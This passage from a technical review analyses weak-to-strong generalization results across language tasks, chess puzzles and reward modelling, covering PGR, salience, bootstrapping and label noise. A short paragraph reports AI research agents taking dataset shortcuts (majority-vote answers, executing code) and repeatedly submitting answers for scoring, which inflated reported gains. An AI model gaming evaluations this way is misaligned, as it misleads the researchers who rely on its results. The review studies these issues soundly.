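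Their linear theory predicts this trade-off, because training on the student's own answers acts like a stronger pull towards the pretrained model. If the supervisor's squared bias is 0.4 and the pretrained model's is 0.1, their lower bound on the student's error is smallest when the pretrained model gets 80% of the weight and the supervisor 20%. Swapping the biases swaps the best weights. A high α therefore suits tasks on which the pretrained student is already better than the supervisor, which may be why it worked for GPT-4 on familiar language tasks.

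More recent work shows the same dependence on what the student already knows. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion weights supervising one of 4 billion. They did not include the confidence loss in their comparison. One method the agents found relied heavily on the student's predictions from before fine-tuning. It worked on chat preferences and on checking mathematical solutions but failed on checking code, where those predictions were much weaker.

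Another of the agents' methods combined the student's initial preferences with an estimate of how reliable each weak label was. It reached a PGR of 78% on the chat data, but the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which may have inflated the figure. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within noise. They found the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

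## Why do gains differ between language tasks, chess and reward modelling?

In the original experiments, students recovered much of the performance gap on language tasks and little of it in reward modelling, while the chess results depended on how far apart the student and its supervisor were. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language tasks and reward modelling among their open questions. Their three settings differ in many ways besides the task, so comparing them can't show what caused the contrast. A few experiments that changed one thing at a time narrow down the explanations.

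### Three different patterns

On the language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors and the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both supervisor and student and often passed 50% for the largest students. These figures are medians over 22 datasets, which vary a lot. For confidentiality, Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers, so other researchers can't link a dataset's result to its properties.

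In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose with the supervisor's size and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. PGR can fall even if the student doesn't get worse, because a higher ceiling lowers it. If the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and the student 30%, PGR is 40% with a ceiling of 45% but only 20% with a ceiling of 70%.

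In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the models were close in size.

### What else differed

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes or no | A single move | Which of two replies is better |
| How the model answers | New layer with two outputs | Writes the move as text | New layer that scores each reply separately |
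| Weak labels | Probabilities | The supervisor's most likely move | Probabilities |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Examples per training step | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | By accuracy on held-out weak labels | None | None |
| Data | 22 public datasets with balanced answers | One public collection of puzzles | A mixture of private preference datasets |
| Student in the paper's headline comparison | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A GPT-3.5-level model |

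An experiment to isolate the effect of the task would have to keep the table's other rows the same. Still, the table rules out some explanations for the low PGR in reward modelling. The form of the labels and the number of possible answers can't explain it, because both match the language tasks. Nor can longer training, since reward modelling had the fewest passes through the data. The lack of early stopping explains only a little, because stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points.

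The chess results are harder to interpret. The student models trained for longest, without early stopping, and only on the supervisor's top move. Any of these could have made the results worse, and Burns and colleagues didn't vary them separately.

### Does a task that the model already knows give a larger gain?

Burns and colleagues suggest that a gain is more likely when the task is "salient" to the student, meaning that the model already represents it prominently. They do not define salience exactly, but one sign of it is that a short prompt is enough to get good answers.

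In the prompting tests described earlier, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. If five examples are enough to identify a task, thousands of weak labels may also be enough, despite their mistakes. This explanation fits the rise in PGR with student size. But the paper has no prompting results for reward modelling, so we can't tell whether that task was less salient.

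The chess results show that prior knowledge of a task isn't enough for a student to gain from weak supervision. The pretraining data included chess games, and the models could already solve many puzzles before fine-tuning, with larger models solving more. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, fine-tuning on its labels made some students worse at the puzzles.

One possible reason is that a model pretrained on games learns to predict the moves people played, including their mistakes, while solving a puzzle requires the best move. Labels from a weak player could teach the student to play at a lower level. That would also fit the agreement results. Larger students matched the supervisor's moves less often, yet with the smallest supervisors they were hardly more accurate. A student that plays like a weak player without copying particular moves would produce this pattern, though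 the experiments don't test this explanation directly.

#### Preparing the student for reward modelling

The best evidence that salience matters comes from an experiment that kept the task and the weak labels the same and changed only how the student was prepared. Before training the student on the weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations in the reward-modelling data, which they call generative fine-tuning. This text included every candidate reply, even those that people had ranked worst, but not the rankings.

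Generative fine-tuning on the reward modelling data raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same fine-tuning. PGR also rose when the supervisors were fine-tuned this way. Combining generative fine-tuning with stopping training at the best point, as measured against correct labels, brought PGR to 30–40%, which is competitive with the language and chess results. Poor preparation of the student for the data can therefore account for a large part of the shortfall in reward modelling.

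The extra training may have taught the student what good replies look like, as well as making the task salient, because some of the replies came from people or from stronger models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers a theoretical explanation for why generative fine-tuning helps. In its model, the student trains on inputs it generates itself, and its accuracy on the supervised task is limited by how closely those inputs concentrate on that task. Generative fine-tuning would increase this concentration. However, the theory came after the result and doesn't predict how much fine-tuning helps.

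### Had the models seen the tasks before?

Many of the language tasks probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, and they warn that this could make their results too optimistic. A future model's training text might contain no examples of its most advanced abilities, which could make them harder to bring out.

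They used image models to test whether a gain is possible without this exposure. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that identified 56.6% of test images correctly. For the students, they trained only a linear layer on features from DINO, a method that pretrains on images without class labels.

| Student's network | Student | Ceiling | Gain in accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
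| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 42% |

The students improved substantially even though their pretraining included no labelled images, so a gain doesn't require earlier exposure to the answers. But this experiment used frozen features and a different kind of data, so it doesn't show how much exposure contributed to the language results.

Exposure doesn't explain the order of the three settings either, because the models had seen plenty of chess. Exposure might still matter within chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in positions that resemble their likely training data. As positions became less familiar, the models' moves got much worse and were more often illegal. Grouping the puzzles by familiarity and comparing the gains would test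 the effect of exposure with the same task, labels and training.

### Are some supervisors' mistakes easier to copy?

The simulated errors described earlier changed PGR so much that gains could differ between the three settings because students can copy mistakes more easily in some than in others.

We don't know whether they did, because Burns and colleagues ran these tests only on language tasks. In reward modelling, as on the language tasks, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes. So the low PGR doesn't come from larger students being better at copying, but it could still come from students of all sizes copying more than they would on a language task.

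Having more possible answers should help the student, provided that the supervisor's mistakes are scattered. On yes-or-no questions, as shown earlier, a student that learns the most common label learns the wrong answer wherever the supervisor is right less than half the time. But if a supervisor is right on 40% of similar chess positions and its mistakes are spread evenly over six other types of move, the right type is still the most common label. Having more answers doesn't help if the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong type is then the most common label.

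The chess labels also left out information that could have helped. If the supervisor gives a wrong move a probability of 35% and the right one 30%, the label records only the wrong move. Training chess students on the full probabilities would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the task.

### Training through intermediate models

Because chess gains were larger when the models were close in size, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several steps, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger student, which labels new puzzles for the next. They used two intermediate models before the largest one, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

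Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each model supervises the next, and each step recovers 40% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling, the students solve 28%, 41% and 56%. If the original supervisor trained the largest model directly and that step recovered 5% of the gap, the student would solve only 23%.

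Bootstrapping improved PGR in chess, especially for the larger students, whose accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR in those settings didn't fall as the gap between the models grew.

That explanation is incomplete. If every step recovered the same share of its gap, bootstrapping should still help, because the last student would learn from a better supervisor. Suppose a reward-modelling supervisor scores 60%, the students' ceilings are 64%, 68% and 72%, and each step recovers 10% of its gap. The final student would score 62.2%, compared with 61.2% for a single step. A preliminary experiment could easily miss a one-point difference. An intermediate student may also be a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests,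 because the mistakes it has kept are the ones that students find hard to correct.

### When PGR misleads across tasks

PGR measures gains relative to each task's accuracy range, so equal values can represent very different gains in accuracy. In the image experiment, ViT-B/8 gained nearly twice as many points as ResNet-50 but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher.

Reward modelling had a narrow range. All the accuracies in the original plots lie between about 60% and 72%, so a PGR of 10% corresponds to roughly one point or less. Part of the reason may be that people often disagree about which reply is better, which puts noise in the test labels. Random noise of this kind doesn't lower PGR by itself. If a share n of the yes-or-no test labels is flipped at random,

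measured accuracy = n + (1 − 2n) × true accuracy

With true accuracies of 70% for the supervisor, 75% for the student and 90% for the ceiling, PGR is 25%. Flipping 20% of the test labels changes the accuracies to 62%, 65% and 74%, and PGR is still 25%. But the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, so PGR becomes more sensitive to chance. Noise in the ceiling model's training labels, however, can lower the ceiling and make PGR look too high.

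A very low ceiling causes a similar problem because it leaves little room between supervisor and ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), Llama and Mistral models had ceilings of only about 7% to 13% on GSM8K. For one pairing in the same paper, the supervisor outperformed the ceiling model on two other tasks, which makes PGR meaningless.

Models can exceed the ceiling. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports image models that did better with its weak-to-strong method than after fine-tuning on the whole dataset, which implies a PGR above 100%.

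PGR also doesn't account for the student's accuracy before training. Suppose a chess supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the untuned student 45%, the trained student 40% and the ceiling model 80%. PGR is 33%, even though training on the weak labels made the student worse. On tasks that the model already knows, researchers should report the untuned student's accuracy alongside PGR.

### Results that keep more of the setup the same

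Wen and colleagues come closest to the comparison that the original experiments lack. They used the same two Qwen models on three tasks, all with yes-or-no labels: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking mathematical solutions and checking code. They tried to remove patterns that would give away the answer, and made sure memorised pretraining data wasn't enough to solve the tasks.

Most of the standard methods that the researchers tuned by hand reached a PGR of only about 20%, and the best of them reached 23% on the chat data. Preference data therefore doesn't always do much worse than other tasks when the models and format are the same. These results also suggest that the high PGR in the original language experiments depended partly on those datasets or on much larger students. The new tests were also demanding because they included examples from different or harder sources than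 the training data.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), methods that AI agents had developed on chat data transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best method had a PGR of 97% on chat, 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best method, which relies on the student's answers from before fine-tuning, reached 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code, where those answers were much weaker. This is direct evidence that salience affects how well a method transfers between tasks, at least for methods that use the student's own answers.

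The mathematics and code tests also had shortcuts. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. Another ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but they show that a high PGR can come from a feature of the dataset rather than from learning from weak labels.

Results can differ just as much within one subject, as in Shi and colleagues' mathematics experiments and Jeon and colleagues' corrupted-image experiments. EleutherAI found gains across 21 language datasets with open models, so the positive results on language tasks aren't specific to the GPT-4 family.

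*DuaShepherd* (2025) reports a gain in a different kind of reward modelling, which scores the steps of mathematical solutions. The training labels were the products of two models' scores. A model trained on these labels chose correct solutions on 51.4% of MATH500 problems, compared with 49.8% when the products were used directly. A much larger model, with 72 billion weights, reached 56.2%, but a larger model might have done better with any labels. PGR can't be calculated for these results because there was no ceiling model trained on correct labels. The results show that a reward model can improve on its labels, but not whether mathematics is easier than chat.

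### Which theory would have predicted the order?

No theory predicted that gains would be largest on language tasks and smallest on reward modelling. To predict this, a theory would need a quantity that researchers can measure in the same way for language tasks, chess and reward modelling.

The misfit in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues might explain the differences. The closest measurement of misfit available for all three settings is student-supervisor agreement, but it gives the wrong trend for chess. Agreement fell as students grew in every setting. Accuracy rose at the same time on language tasks, but it stayed almost flat in chess with the smallest supervisors. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these experiments.

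The neighbourhood theory of Lang and colleagues gives a plausible reason why chess is harder than the language tasks. Moving one pawn can change the best move, so a mislabelled chess position may have few neighbours with the same correct answer, whereas rewording a question rarely changes its answer. The theory does not similarly explain the poor results in reward modelling, because rewording a reply will often leave the preference unchanged. Testing the theory would require measuring the expansion in each setting, which was not done in the original experiments.

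Salience is easier to measure. In the pretraining study by Yao and colleagues, the accuracy of a linear probe on each Pythia checkpoint explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy on the harmlessness task, and it was a better predictor than pretraining loss. Since the task and the supervisor stayed the same, this is good evidence that what the student knows beforehand matters. But the students may have been linear probes on frozen features too, which would make a close relationship unsurprising. The result also covers only one task, so it doesn't show that probe accuracy would rank different tasks by their gains. The chess results suggest that it might not, given how much the untuned models already knew about chess.

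A better predictor of the gain would probably have to compare how easily the student learns the true task with how easily it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers could estimate both by training some copies of the student on a few thousand correct labels and others on labels that mark where the supervisor is wrong. The theories in which the student learns the truth first imply a larger gain on tasks where the correct labels are much easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. Measuring both for chess, chat preferences and a set of language tasks, with the same models and the same type of label, would show whether the difference correctly ranks the tasks by the size of their gains.
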